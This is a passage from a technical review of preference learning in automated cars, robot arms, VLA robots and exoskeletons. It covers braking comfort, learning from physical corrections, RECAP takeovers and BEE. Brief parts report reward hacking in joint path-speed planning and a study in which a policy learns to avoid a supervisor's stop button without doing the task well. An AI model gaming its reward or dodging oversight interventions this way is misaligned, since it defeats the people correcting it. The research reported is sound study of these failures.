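Braking preferences depend on what the passenger can see. *Balancing comfort and efficiency* (Carlowitz, Madigan, Goodridge et al., 2026) reports a test in which 41 people rode around a track in a real automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². From 50 km/h, the car takes about 64 metres to stop at the gentlest rate and about 28 at the hardest. Passengers generally preferred the two gentler rates, but accepted the hardest when a pedestrian came into view unexpectedly. At blind intersections, the approach of another car made less difference to their comfort. A single figure for "comfortable braking" would therefore sometimes be wrong even for one passenger.

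Another person's driving may be a better guide to what a passenger finds comfortable than the passenger's own. In *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner, Madigan et al., 2024), 36 people compared steady braking with two stepwise patterns taken from a trained chauffeur. They preferred the smoother stepwise patterns overall, though not at stop signs. A chauffeur's job is to drive for the passenger's comfort, so the recorded braking was already an attempt to do what the automated car should do.

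Some evidence does support matching the car's driving style to its owner's. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, had people ride in a moving simulator with three automated driving styles and also drive the route themselves. The closer the automated car was to a person's own speed, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and position in the lane, the more comfortable and natural the ride felt. In Vasile and colleagues' study, the automated car drove defensively on the motorway, and defensive and moderate drivers found it more comfortable than aggressive drivers did.

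These findings are compatible with the preference for larger gaps if a passenger wants the car to drive like her but more cautiously. Somebody who keeps a one-second gap might want one and a half seconds, and somebody who keeps two might want two and a half. Among a few styles on offer, the one nearest her own would then often be the most comfortable, but an exact copy would still follow too closely. On this reading, an owner's driving is worth recording, but the car also needs to learn how much more cautious she wants it to be, which it cannot learn from her driving alone.

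### Models that learn to resemble a driver

The newest personalised models mostly leave the shift out. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR, tunes a VLA to individual drivers. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background and habits, then drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a wheel and pedals. One network turns the questionnaire into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the recorded driving. Training makes the two lists more similar when they belong to the same driver and less similar when they don't. The VLA receives the questionnaire's list as an input and earns more reward the more closely its actions match what that driver did in the same situation, so a perfect copy would score highest.

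The model works well by that standard. Ten evaluators compared its driving with the drivers' own recordings and rated the similarity out of 10. Average ratings for the four drivers in the main comparison ranged from 7.8 to 8.7, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for an older method. The training data included no driving from two of the four, so the model had only their questionnaires to work from. But the evaluators judged resemblance, and none of them rode in the car as its owner.

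A user can also give the car an instruction such as "I'm in a rush". A language model then proposes how much the reward should weigh safety, efficiency and comfort, and experts review the proposal. The language model also supplies the steering and acceleration limits below which the ride counts as comfortable. Five people scored video clips of the results, so they could not feel the braking.

For *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 people repeatedly driving the same four routes in the CARLA simulator, for a total of 55 hours. Their reward model converts a stretch of driving into ten numbers that describe its style, and they tune the last part of a driving model to match the owner's numbers. They measure success with a similarity score that approaches 1 as two sets of drives become more alike. The score is 0.941 for different drives by the same person and 0.681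 for drives by different people. Tuning raised the average similarity between the model and its owner from 0.665 to 0.680, so the tuned car resembled its owner about as much as another participant did.

Even so, 76 per cent of 50 people preferred the tuned model to the untuned one on one route, and 72 per cent on another. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that their similarity score agrees with human perception. A simpler explanation is that people may just have liked the better driver, since tuning also raised the model's general driving score from 58 to 70. The comparison also did not include a more cautious version of the owner's style, which would be the better choice judging by Basu and colleagues' result.

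*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) represents each passenger as a formula. One passenger, "Bob", scores each moment as his speed, minus twice the forward or backward acceleration, minus three times the sideways acceleration, minus four times his predicted motion sickness. This is a reasonable way to check that a controller can find a preference somebody has already written down, but no such formula is available for real passengers.

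### Learning from the person in the car

A car can instead learn from what its owner does while it is driving her. In *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024), people rode in a real car and told it what they wanted, and success meant that they took over less often. With direct instructions, the takeover rate fell from 19.44 per cent under the default settings to 5.56 per cent. With indirect hints, it fell from 36.11 to 8.33 per cent. All four percentages are multiples of 1/36, so the drop with direct instructions may be from as few as seven takeovers to two. A takeover is at least something the rider does, and it is easier to interpret than a change in heart rate or skin conductance, which some comfort studies use.

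Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, went furthest in consulting drivers. Their system, developed at Porsche, controls a car's speed while the driver steers and supervises. It learns from the moments when the driver presses a pedal or changes the set speed. People react late, so the software assumes that the driver wanted the change somewhat earlier. They also overreact, so for pedal presses it averages the driver's speed and the planned speed. If the planned speed was 70 km/h and the driver accelerated to 90, the system aims for about 80 next time, and the driver can press the pedal again if that is still too slow.

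Forty-three regular users of driver assistance tried the ordinary system in a moving simulator, then one that learned from their overrides. Their average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and 40 of them rated the learning system's speeds higher. They spent 23 per cent of their driving time overriding it, compared with 55 per cent for the ordinary system. Everyone tried the ordinary system first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The new system also learned from accidental pedal presses, and drivers found it irritating to undo the effects. Several drivers preferred the ordinary system overall because the new one did not explain why it departed from the speed on the display. The study did not test a car that copied each person's manual driving, so it does not show whether learning from overrides works better than imitation.

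## Pushing a robot's arm to correct its path

Someone who pushes a robot's arm moves several joints at once, and it is not obvious which of the resulting changes she wanted. Pressing a car's accelerator is much easier to interpret because it changes only the car's speed.

Most robots that work close to people don't try to find out why a person pushes them. They run under impedance control, so the arm springs back to its planned path when the person lets go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that carries a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. A person sees that the mug would break if it slipped from that height, and pushes the arm down. The arm rises again as soon as she lets go, so she has to hold it down all the way to the table.

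Bajcsy and colleagues argue that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. The push is therefore evidence that the robot's objective is wrong, so the robot should change it at once and carry the mug lower for the rest of the trip. In 2026, research on corrections still builds on this idea.

### From a push to new weights

The robot scores each possible path with a reward made up of *features*, which are measurable aspects of the movement such as closeness to the table or distance from a laptop. Each feature has a weight:

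reward = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … − λ × (size of the person's push)²

The last term, in which λ is a fixed positive number, penalises any path that people have to keep correcting. An engineer chooses the features. The method assumes that the person knows the right weights, whether or not she can state them. The robot plans the path that scores highest under its current estimate of those weights.

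A push lasts a moment and acts on one part of the movement. To estimate the whole path the person would have preferred, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push:

corrected path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × push

Here μ sets how far a push of a given size bends the path. The matrix A ties each point on the path to its neighbours, so the bend is smooth and the start and end stay where they were. The robot then measures the features along both paths and updates its weights:

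new weights = old weights + α × (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

The step size α sets how much the robot learns from one push. Bajcsy and colleagues derive the rule from a model in which people prefer paths with a high reward but avoid pushing further than they need to. The update moves the weights towards the values that make the observed push most probable. The robot then plans a new path and follows it, repeating the cycle for as long as the person is pushing.

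The table works through one update with made-up numbers. Both features run from 0 to 1, averaged along the path, and α is 0.5.

| | Closeness to table | Uprightness of mug |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Feature on planned path | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Feature on corrected path | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Difference | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| New weight | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The robot now gives more weight to staying close to the table, so it will carry the mug lower without further help. It will also do this at other tables, which it could not have learned by only keeping the bent path. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in a simulation where the robot had to steer a cup around a laptop. The robot that learned weights needed four corrections, fewer than the one that only kept each bend.

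Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on ten people with technical backgrounds, who corrected a real arm in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it lower and taking it around a laptop. Participants used significantly less force and time to correct the learning robot than an arm that only behaved like a spring, and the learning robot's movements were closer to the desired ones. On a seven-point scale, their ratings of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1. They did not find it more predictable, and one said that after a hard push it would seem to "fall into another mode and then do things correctly".

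The spring-like arm could not learn, so the learning robot was always likely to do better. The more serious limitation is that the experimenters chose the correct path for each task and showed it to the participants beforehand. The study is good evidence that people can push a robot's arm to convey a path they have just seen. It did not test whether pushes reveal a preference that the person has never put into words.

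### One push, several changes

In the made-up example, the person wanted only to lower the mug, but her push also tipped it slightly. The robot therefore reduced the weight on uprightness from 0.50 to 0.45. It may now tilt the mug more, and she will have to push again to reverse the change.

In 2018, the same researchers proposed a remedy, which Losey and colleagues describe in full. The robot updates only the feature that the push changed most. In the example, closeness changed by 0.30 and uprightness by 0.10, so the weight on closeness still rises to 0.35 but the weight on uprightness stays at 0.50. The person can correct the angle with a separate push. The features have to be on comparable scales, or the robot will keep picking whichever has the largest numbers.

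In simulation, restricting the robot to updating one feature at a time made no difference when the simulated person pushed accurately. When she tended to pull the cup towards her body by accident, she had to correct the robot in an average of 3.56 time steps with the restriction, compared with 5.24 when the robot updated every feature.

The results with twelve real people were mixed. When the robot started with the wrong weights for both the height and the angle of a cup, it learned both more accurately by updating one feature at a time. When only the height weight was wrong, this method was better at leaving the angle weight alone, but the robot learned the height weight significantly less well. This is probably because the robot learned nothing about height from any push that happened to tilt the cup more than it lowered it.

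In both tasks, the one-feature robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. But the experimenters had told them which method the robot was using, which may have influenced their ratings. The restriction did not significantly reduce how hard or how long people pushed.

Both rules also treat each push in isolation, although people sometimes push only to fix the side effects of their previous push. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a method that learns from a series of connected pushes.

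### When the robot has no feature for what matters

Updating one feature at a time does not help if the right feature is not on the list. Suppose the robot can measure closeness to the table but not the angle of the mug. The person twists the gripper to level the mug, and her hand happens to lower the arm a little. The robot can only attribute the push to closeness, so it gives closeness more weight and carries the mug lower, still tilted. She lifts the arm back up, and the weight falls again. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows a robot in this situation moving up and down along its path as it learns and unlearns a preference the person does not have.

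This can happen even if the robot keeps a probability for every possible set of weights instead of a single best guess. Those probabilities only compare the explanations the robot already has, so if all of them are wrong, the robot can still become confident in the one that fits least badly.

The remedy that Bobu and colleagues propose uses the *noisily rational* choice model, which assumes that people tend to choose good actions but do not always manage it:

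probability of a push ∝ exp(−β × cost of the push)

The cost combines how bad the resulting path is, according to the robot's features and weights, with the effort of pushing. The coefficient β describes how strongly people favor pushes with a lower cost. If β is zero, every push is equally likely whatever the person wants, so the robot learns nothing from it. If β is infinite, people always choose the push with the lowest cost. A push whose cost is one unit lower than another's is 2.7 times as likely when β is 1 and about 150 times as likely when β is 5.

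Earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it for each push, by comparing the push with the gentlest one that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

β = *k* / (2λ × (size of actual push² − size of gentlest push²))

Here *k* is the number of separate directions in which a person can push, such as seven for an arm with seven joints. Someone who wants the mug lower will push roughly straight down, so her push is close to the gentlest one that would lower the mug that far, and β is high. Someone levelling the mug mostly twists the gripper. A much weaker push would have lowered the arm just as far, so β is low. To take invented sizes, if *k* = 2, λ = 1 and the actual push is 3, β is about 1.7 when the gentlest push is 2.9 and about 0.13 when it is 1.

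The robot turns this estimate into a factor *p* between 0 and 1, which is roughly the probability that the push was about a feature it knows:

new weights = old weights + α × *p* × (difference in features)

A low β makes *p* small, so the robot barely changes its weights. To find out which values of β count as low, Bobu and colleagues told twelve people what to correct and recorded their pushes.

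The researchers then tested the method on twelve people who did not know how the two versions of the robot worked. When the robot had the relevant feature, estimating β made no significant difference to how closely it followed the desired path. When the feature was missing, estimating β made the robot stray significantly less from that path, and its weights changed less. Participants reported less unintended learning, but they did not feel that the robot completed the task or understood them significantly better. This is to be expected, because ignoring a push prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson but does not teach it the right one.

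The method can also infer the wrong goal. In another test, people guided the arm by hand to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, for which it did have a feature. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Paths that kept the cup away from the body but not from the laptop lowered its confidence. Varied examples therefore help, but a person correcting a robot in her kitchen has no reason to provide them.

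A low β can also mean that the person pushes inefficiently. Somebody with a tremor or a weak arm may do this even when the robot has the right feature, and the robot would then discount their corrections. This study's participants were between 18 and 30, so its results cannot show how often this would happen to the people most likely to need a robot carer.

Even a feature with the right name can measure the wrong thing. Bobu and colleagues defined closeness to the table as a sum of distances along the whole path. The path that scores best on this measure drops straight to the tabletop, then skims along it. Most people who demonstrated how to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, and the model treated the difference as noise. The specification gap is in the feature's definition, so learning a more accurate weight would not close it.

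### Where the arm goes and how fast it moves

Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledged that preferences about timing would need a different approach, and Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), a plain-language account by the researchers, lists them as an open problem. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its path in space, then looks for changes in features such as height and distance. If a person holds the arm back because it is moving too fast, the path shifts slightly, and the robot interprets the shift as a preference about where the arm should be. The points on its new plan are evenly spaced, so no choice of weights could make the arm slow down in one place and speed up in another.

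*An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses one set of weights for the path and another for the speed. The person guides the arm by hand through a complete movement instead of pushing it as it works. The robot compares this movement with its own plan and applies the same update rule as before. It measures speed separately near an obstacle and far from it, so it can learn to slow down when passing one.

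The robot plans its path first and then its speed along that path. Avaei and colleagues found that planning both together led to reward hacking, although they do not use the term. If the weights favoured high speed, the robot took a longer route where it could move fast. If they favoured a certain region, it moved slowly there, because each extra moment in the region added to the reward.

Fourteen people taught a robot to carry tomatoes past an obstacle. They could choose their own preferences, unlike the participants in the earlier push studies. Most wanted a steady, medium speed, but at least one wanted the robot to slow down near the obstacle and at least one wanted it to speed up. They guided the arm for an average of 16.5 seconds before they were satisfied, and most accepted its movements in new layouts without further teaching.

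The evidence is weaker for speed than for the path. Planning the speed took up to three minutes, so the experimenters used a simplified version that learned speed preferences from one separate demonstration and never updated them. A second experiment, which measured how closely the robot matched people's demonstrations, covered only the path. Avaei and colleagues tested the full method in simulation, with one demonstration and nine altered layouts. Of the methods compared, only this one made the robot slow down near the obstacle every time the preference called for it. The 2017 method could not represent the preference at all. But the person gives up the main convenience of a push, which is that the robot changes its behavior during the task.

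### Learning features, and learning from when people push

Once a robot detects that it is missing a feature, a person can teach it that feature using a 2021 method called Feature Expansive Reward Learning. The person moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to well clear of it. A neural network then learns a quantity that falls steadily along each movement, and the robot can add this quantity to its list of features.

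Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that moving the arm still leaves the reason for the correction unclear. Dragging it away from a laptop also takes it away from the cup beside the laptop and from the edge of the table. They let the person move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion in a virtual version of the scene (extended reality), and she rearranges the objects until the motion is acceptable. If she moves only the laptop, the laptop must have been the problem. She can also teach preferences that no movement of the arm could express, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop when the robot is touching neither.

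In a test with a laptop and a harmless cup side by side, none of the models learned from movements of the arm alone that only the laptop mattered. When the examples moved the laptop instead of the arm, one of the new models learned a good approximation of the right feature. That model relies on relations the researchers specified by hand, such as the distance from the gripper to each object. Two models that learned the relations themselves marked too wide an area as forbidden, but were better at learning that the robot needs to avoid the laptop only when it is carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues made all the examples themselves, so it is unclear whether other people would edit a scene as cleanly.

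The timing of a correction is also informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied 876 corrections by 120 people. They used two kinds of comparison to train models that score the robot's behaviour. The first assumes that the person prefers her corrected path to what the robot was about to do, but not that her path is ideal. The second uses the seconds before she intervened, assuming that she thought the robot's behaviour was getting worse, either throughout or after an initial improvement.

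Comparing the corrected path with the planned one was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal. The seconds before the correction helped predict when people would intervene. Combining the two worked well for both purposes, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data. A robot that can predict a correction could change course before anybody has to push it. However, the goals in this test were only positions on a flat workspace. The timing of a push also shows when the person lost patience with the robot, not how fast she wants it to move.

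None of these methods has a feature for how hard the robot presses. If a robot with only a height feature wiped the woman's forearm too firmly and she pushed its arm up, it would learn to keep the cloth higher and might stop touching her skin. A high β would not prevent this, because pushing straight up is an efficient way to change the height. Newer methods do not necessarily solve the problem. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) learn corrections from people taking over a VLA, and they say in *OOPSIERECOVER* that their method does not explicitly represent contact forces either.

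## Taking over from a general-purpose robot model

A push on a robot's arm can adjust the weights of a few features because an engineer has listed those features in advance. A VLA has billions of learned numbers instead of such a list, and nobody knows which to change to make the robot carry a mug lower. So when a VLA makes a mistake, an operator usually takes over by remote control, performs the next movements herself and hands control back. The model then trains on what she did.

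*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained a VLA in this way to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's own practice. The robot has two arms with simple grippers. Its model receives images from three cameras and the positions of the joints and grippers, and outputs new target positions for a control system that runs at 50 steps a second. The model receives no force readings, so how hard an operator presses is reflected only in how deep she sets the target positions.

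### How RECAP judges an action

RECAP starts with a VLA already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. The team trains it further on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso, and then lets the robot attempt it. The robot makes some attempts alone. During others, an expert watches and takes over when something goes wrong. People label every attempt a success or a failure.

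That label and the time taken are all that the reward contains:

- 0 for the last step of a successful attempt
- −C for the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant
- −1 for every other step

A second, smaller network, the *value function*, looks at the situation and predicts the total reward still to come. If it expects the robot to succeed after another 2,000 steps, its prediction is −2,000, which the software rescales to between −1 and 0. RECAP uses these predictions to work out whether the robot's actions turned out better than expected:

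advantage = reward over the next 50 steps + value after those steps − value now

Fifty steps take one second. Suppose the value function predicts 2,000 more steps now and 1,900 a second later. The advantage is −50 − 1,900 + 2,000 = 50, because the robot has done 100 steps' worth of work in 50. If the later prediction is 1,980 instead, the advantage is −30.

An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold. The team generally sets the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's attempts are positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had already produced a reliable but slow robot, they set it so that only about 10 per cent were. The VLA trains on both positive and negative actions, each labelled "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input. After training, the software always supplies "Advantage: positive" when the robot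 runs, so the model produces the kind of action that received that label.

Takeovers bypass this test because the team labels every action the expert takes as positive, whatever its estimated advantage. Labels for the robot's own actions in the same attempt still depend on the value function. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they say that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which describes training a humanoid robot for shops, nevertheless adopts the rule unchanged.

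The value function also makes errors, because it scores the same recordings it was trained on. *SimPT* (2026) shows a standard RECAP prediction rising before the robot's gripper had closed on anything. The prediction from a value function that had not been trained on that recording rose mainly while the gripper was closing. With recordings scored this way and some smoothing, the trained robot model succeeded in 24 of 25 scenarios, compared with 18 for standard RECAP.

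### What practice and takeovers each contributed

The robot improved most at making espresso and folding a varied pile of laundry, where it completed more than twice as many successful attempts per hour as it had after demonstrations alone and failed about half as often. In longer runs, it made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the company's plain-language account, adds that the robot folded 50 items it had not seen before and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

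| Task | Attempts alone | Attempts with takeovers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | none | 50% more successes per hour, over 90% success |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | successes per hour more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | successes per hour doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
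| Espresso | 414 | 429 | successes per hour more than doubled, over 90% success |

The T-shirt result shows that practice can help without any takeovers. The team collected no takeovers for this task because the robot had become nearly as fast as the experts, which made it hard to correct. The other three tasks used data from both practice and takeovers, so their gains cannot be divided between the two.

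In the version of their paper presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026, Amin and colleagues added a comparison on T-shirts and shorts. A model trained only on demonstrations and takeovers did worse than one that also learned from practice. It is unclear which takeovers they used, since this task's practice rounds had no corrections, according to both versions of the paper. They add that whether takeovers or practice helps more depends on the task, and that using both generally works best, but they do not report results for espresso or boxes without takeovers.

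A further test might have separated the effect of practice from that of takeovers. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where it often got this wrong. After two rounds of RECAP, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. According to the main text of the 2025 paper, this came from practice without any takeovers, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test as well as about 1,000 autonomous ones. So there is good evidence that practice helps, but the contribution of takeovers remains unmeasured.

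### Care that the reward can and cannot teach

Force affects RECAP's reward only when it changes the outcome or how long the attempt takes. Human judges check the quality of a fold, damage to a box and the stability of the stack, and an espresso attempt fails if the robot drops the coffee holder or spills the drink. A grip that ruins a box can therefore make the whole attempt fail, but a grip just short of that doesn't lower the reward. The value function also predicts a lower value when rough handling takes time to repair, as in one recording where the robot's arm swings up and crumples a folded shirt.

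The robot has no such way to learn to be quiet. The model has no microphone, and none of the criteria mentions sound. Judges could in principle fail an attempt because the robot banged the coffee holder into the machine. But they give only one label to an attempt that can last several minutes, so the value function would have to infer from silent images when the robot was too loud.

Some kinds of care reduce the reward. Suppose that setting a cup down gently takes one second, or 50 steps, longer than letting it drop the last centimetre, and that the cup is undamaged either way. The gentle version has the lower advantage because it takes longer, so it is more likely to get the negative label. This matters more when the threshold is stricter, and the 10 per cent threshold for T-shirts was chosen to favour speed.

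Amin and colleagues report neither forces nor noise, so it is unclear whether practice made their robot rougher. Engineers can exaggerate the difference between positive and negative actions while the robot is running, but they warn that doing this too much can make its movements overly aggressive.

Demonstrations may include many careful movements, but once practice begins, RECAP's value function labels them too, and a slow demonstration can be labeled negative. Expert takeovers are the only part of the practice data in which a slow, considerate movement keeps its positive label however long it takes.

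But the expert can still apply pressure only through position commands. *TORL-VLA* (2026) describes a system that could record that pressure better because it combines takeovers with force measurements at the robot's fingertips. So far the system has only opened a latched box, and the paper reports only success rates and times, so it has not shown that a robot can learn a considerate touch from takeovers either.

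### What an expert lets pass

An expert takes over when she notices something worth correcting. Physical Intelligence says that corrections work well for "obvious or egregious mistakes", and leaves the finer details to practice. This makes sense for speed, which the reward measures. But the reward does not measure comfort, so practice cannot improve a touch that is merely unpleasant. An expert watching from across the room would not correct it either, because she could not tell a wipe at four newtons from a wipe at one.

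Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analyse this problem mathematically. They consider a supervisor who can only press a stop button, and all the policies that make her press it as rarely as possible. They then ask how much the best and worst of these policies differ in how well they do what she wants. If the difference is small, avoiding the button is enough to learn the task, but if it is large, the robot can avoid the button and still behave badly. In their example, a supervisor stops a simulated lunar lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground, and a policy trained only to avoid being stopped learns to stay away from the ground.

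That mistake would not occur under RECAP, because hovering forever would count as failure. But the one-newton and four-newton wipes both leave the arm clean and neither prompts a takeover, so in RECAP the choice between them depends mostly on speed. Pronovost and colleagues instead keep the robot close to its earlier policy. That would preserve whatever pressure it learned from the demonstrations, which is probably safer for the woman, though no closer to her own preference.

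Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue in *MILE* that most methods waste the moments when the expert does nothing. They model when people step in, so their method can also learn from inaction, which suggests that the robot's behaviour was acceptable. This is a good inference about things the expert can perceive, but an operator who cannot feel the pressure the robot applies has not approved it by leaving the robot alone. Even for visible errors, when a person takes over reflects their tolerance for error, as *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) points out. Behaviour just inside that limit may be far from what the person would choose.

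The takeovers are also less reliable than RECAP's labels imply. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised simulated robots on three tasks, and tended to step in when progress stalled. The human action had a higher estimated long-term reward than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. A rule that labels every takeover positive would also have labelled the human action positive when it was no better than the robot's. Physical Intelligence's experts may well do better, but the company has not published a comparable figure.

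*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) found in simulation that late takeovers are generally less useful than prompt ones because they teach the robot less about avoiding the error. If the robot jams the coffee holder, the expert frees it and the attempt succeeds, a method that credits the whole attempt will also reinforce the jam. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) therefore applies the outcome only to what the robot does after the expert hands back control. RECAP is partly protected because a jam wastes time and so lowers the advantage, but its value function still trains on the rescued attempts.

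### Staying close to the person where corrections agree

In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) train π0.5 on demonstrations of one task and then freeze it. A small additional network adjusts each movement the frozen model proposes. They use takeovers to train another network, the correction model, rather than treating them as actions to copy. The correction model learns how a person would change a given proposal and how much such changes vary. It estimates the variation separately for each *dimension* of the action, such as the angle of one joint.

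The adjusting network tries to maximise the expected reward without straying far from the frozen model's proposal, subject to a limit:

average over dimensions of [(robot's action − predicted human action) / spread of corrections]² ≤ ε

In the phone-charging task below, ε is 0.3. Suppose the robot has two joints, and a person's corrections spread by one degree on the first and three degrees on the second. The first joint may then depart from her correction by up to 0.8 degrees, or the second by up to 2.3 degrees, provided the other joint matches her correction exactly. The robot therefore has to follow her closely where her corrections agree, but can look for something better where they vary. In practice, the limit works as a penalty that grows in situations where the robot keeps exceeding it, so the robot still exceeds it sometimes.

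Zhao and colleagues, most of whom work at the robot company AgiBot, tested BEE on plugging in a phone charger, hanging a snack packet on a rack, aligning a cloth with a frame and, in simulation, placing a bowl on a plate. They limited each real task to 90 episodes on the robot and used about 20 of these to collect corrections before practice began. The table gives success rates over 60 trials per task, with the share of practice time under human control in brackets. RLT is an earlier method that trains on the person's corrections instead of the model's proposals.

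| Task | Before practice | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% (22.5%) | 100.0% (12.2%) |
| Snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% (62.1%) | 85.0% (17.0%) |
| Cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% (85.3%) | 90.0% (65.3%) |
| Bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% (26.2%) | 90.0% (27.4%) |

DAgger, which adds the corrections to the training data and simply imitates them, lowered success on the phone charger from 90 to 63.3 per cent. This is a reason for caution about RECAP's positive labels, but it doesn't test them, because RECAP mixes its takeovers with far more practice data. RLT had no public code, so Zhao and colleagues rebuilt it. Their version reached 96.7 per cent on the charger with about three times as much data, which suggests that BEE's advantage on that task is mainly that it learns faster.

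The evidence for treating dimensions separately is more mixed. On the phone charger task, corrections varied about three times as much on the least consistent joint as on the most consistent one. But replacing the separate limits with a single overall limit didn't change the success rate, which had little room left to improve. The same change greatly reduced success on the snack packet task, but the paper does not report how much corrections varied along each dimension for that task.

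### Indifference or difficulty

A person's corrections may vary along a dimension because she doesn't care about it, or because she cares but finds it hard to control. *VIDP* (2026) takes the first view. Where people's movements differ across demonstrations, it assumes that the task needs little precision and makes the robot's arm more compliant. *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026) objects that under this rule high variation always produces low stiffness. There is particular reason to suspect difficulty in takeovers, because they happen when things are going wrong. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that data from takeovers of robots with many-jointed hands contain clumsy recoveries and "panic-induced noise".

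BEE does not depend on which explanation is right, as long as the reward measures what the person was trying to achieve. An operator fumbling with a charger cares a great deal about its angle, but the reward also depends on that angle, because a crooked plug doesn't go in. The robot can safely ignore the variation in her angles and find the right one by practice. If she doesn't care about the angle of the elbow, the robot can choose that freely too. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) relies on the reward in a similar way. It uses human corrections to decide which combinations of joints to adjust and roughly how far, and learns the adjustment itself by trial and error.

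The difference matters when the reward does not measure what the woman wants. Suppose a robot is wiping her forearm, and the operator correcting it can see the cloth but cannot feel how hard it presses. The operator's corrections will be consistent about where the cloth should go but will vary in depth, and so in pressure. BEE would hold the robot to the operator's path but give it the most freedom in depth, so a reward for finishing the job would determine the pressure, which the woman cares about most.

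Corrections can vary for other reasons too. One degree of movement at the shoulder shifts the gripper much further than one degree at the wrist, so the arm's geometry alone may make people consistent at one joint and careless at another. If several people make the corrections, the variation may come from differences between their preferences, even if each person's preference is firm. Zhao and colleagues list multiple operators as future work and note that their estimates of variation are less reliable where they have few corrections.

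An experiment could separate some of these explanations by having operators correct the same robot with and without force feedback. Feeling the contact should reduce variation caused by difficulty but leave variation caused by indifference about the same. Zhao and colleagues' success rates do not distinguish between the two, because a robot could score well either by improving on a person's fumbling or by ignoring details the person never cared about.

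## Tuning a walking exoskeleton by energy use or by feel

Someone wearing a powered exoskeleton feels what it does at every step, unlike an operator correcting a wiping robot, who does not feel the cloth. Engineers can also measure how much energy the wearer uses while walking. They can tune the exoskeleton to reduce this energy use, or let the wearer adjust it until it feels right. Studies disagree about whether the two methods lead to the same settings.

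### What the motors add

A walking exoskeleton is a frame strapped to the body, with motors or air pistons that add torque (turning force) at the hip or ankle. At the hip, extension torque helps move the leg backwards while the foot is on the ground, and flexion torque helps move it forwards for the next step. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a device with a motor beside each hip. Its peak torque of 12 newton metres is about 17 per cent of the peak hip extension torque in ordinary walking, so the wearer still does most of the work.

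Four timings define the assistance: when the torque switches from flexion to extension, when extension peaks, when the torque switches back, and when flexion peaks. Each is a percentage of the stride, which starts when the heel lands and lasts about a second. The size of the torque is another setting. A wearer may notice the motor pushing her leg back as she tries to swing it forwards, but she probably wouldn't think to ask for the peak at 20 per cent of the stride instead of 25.

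### Searching for the cheapest walk

In *human-in-the-loop optimisation*, an algorithm chooses a setting, the wearer walks with it, and her measured response is used to choose the next one. The usual target is *metabolic cost*, the rate at which her body uses energy to walk, in watts per kilogram of body weight. Researchers estimate this rate by using a mask to measure the oxygen she breathes in and the carbon dioxide she breathes out, then subtract the rate for standing still. Unlike brain activity or skin conductance, metabolic cost has an agreed physical meaning.

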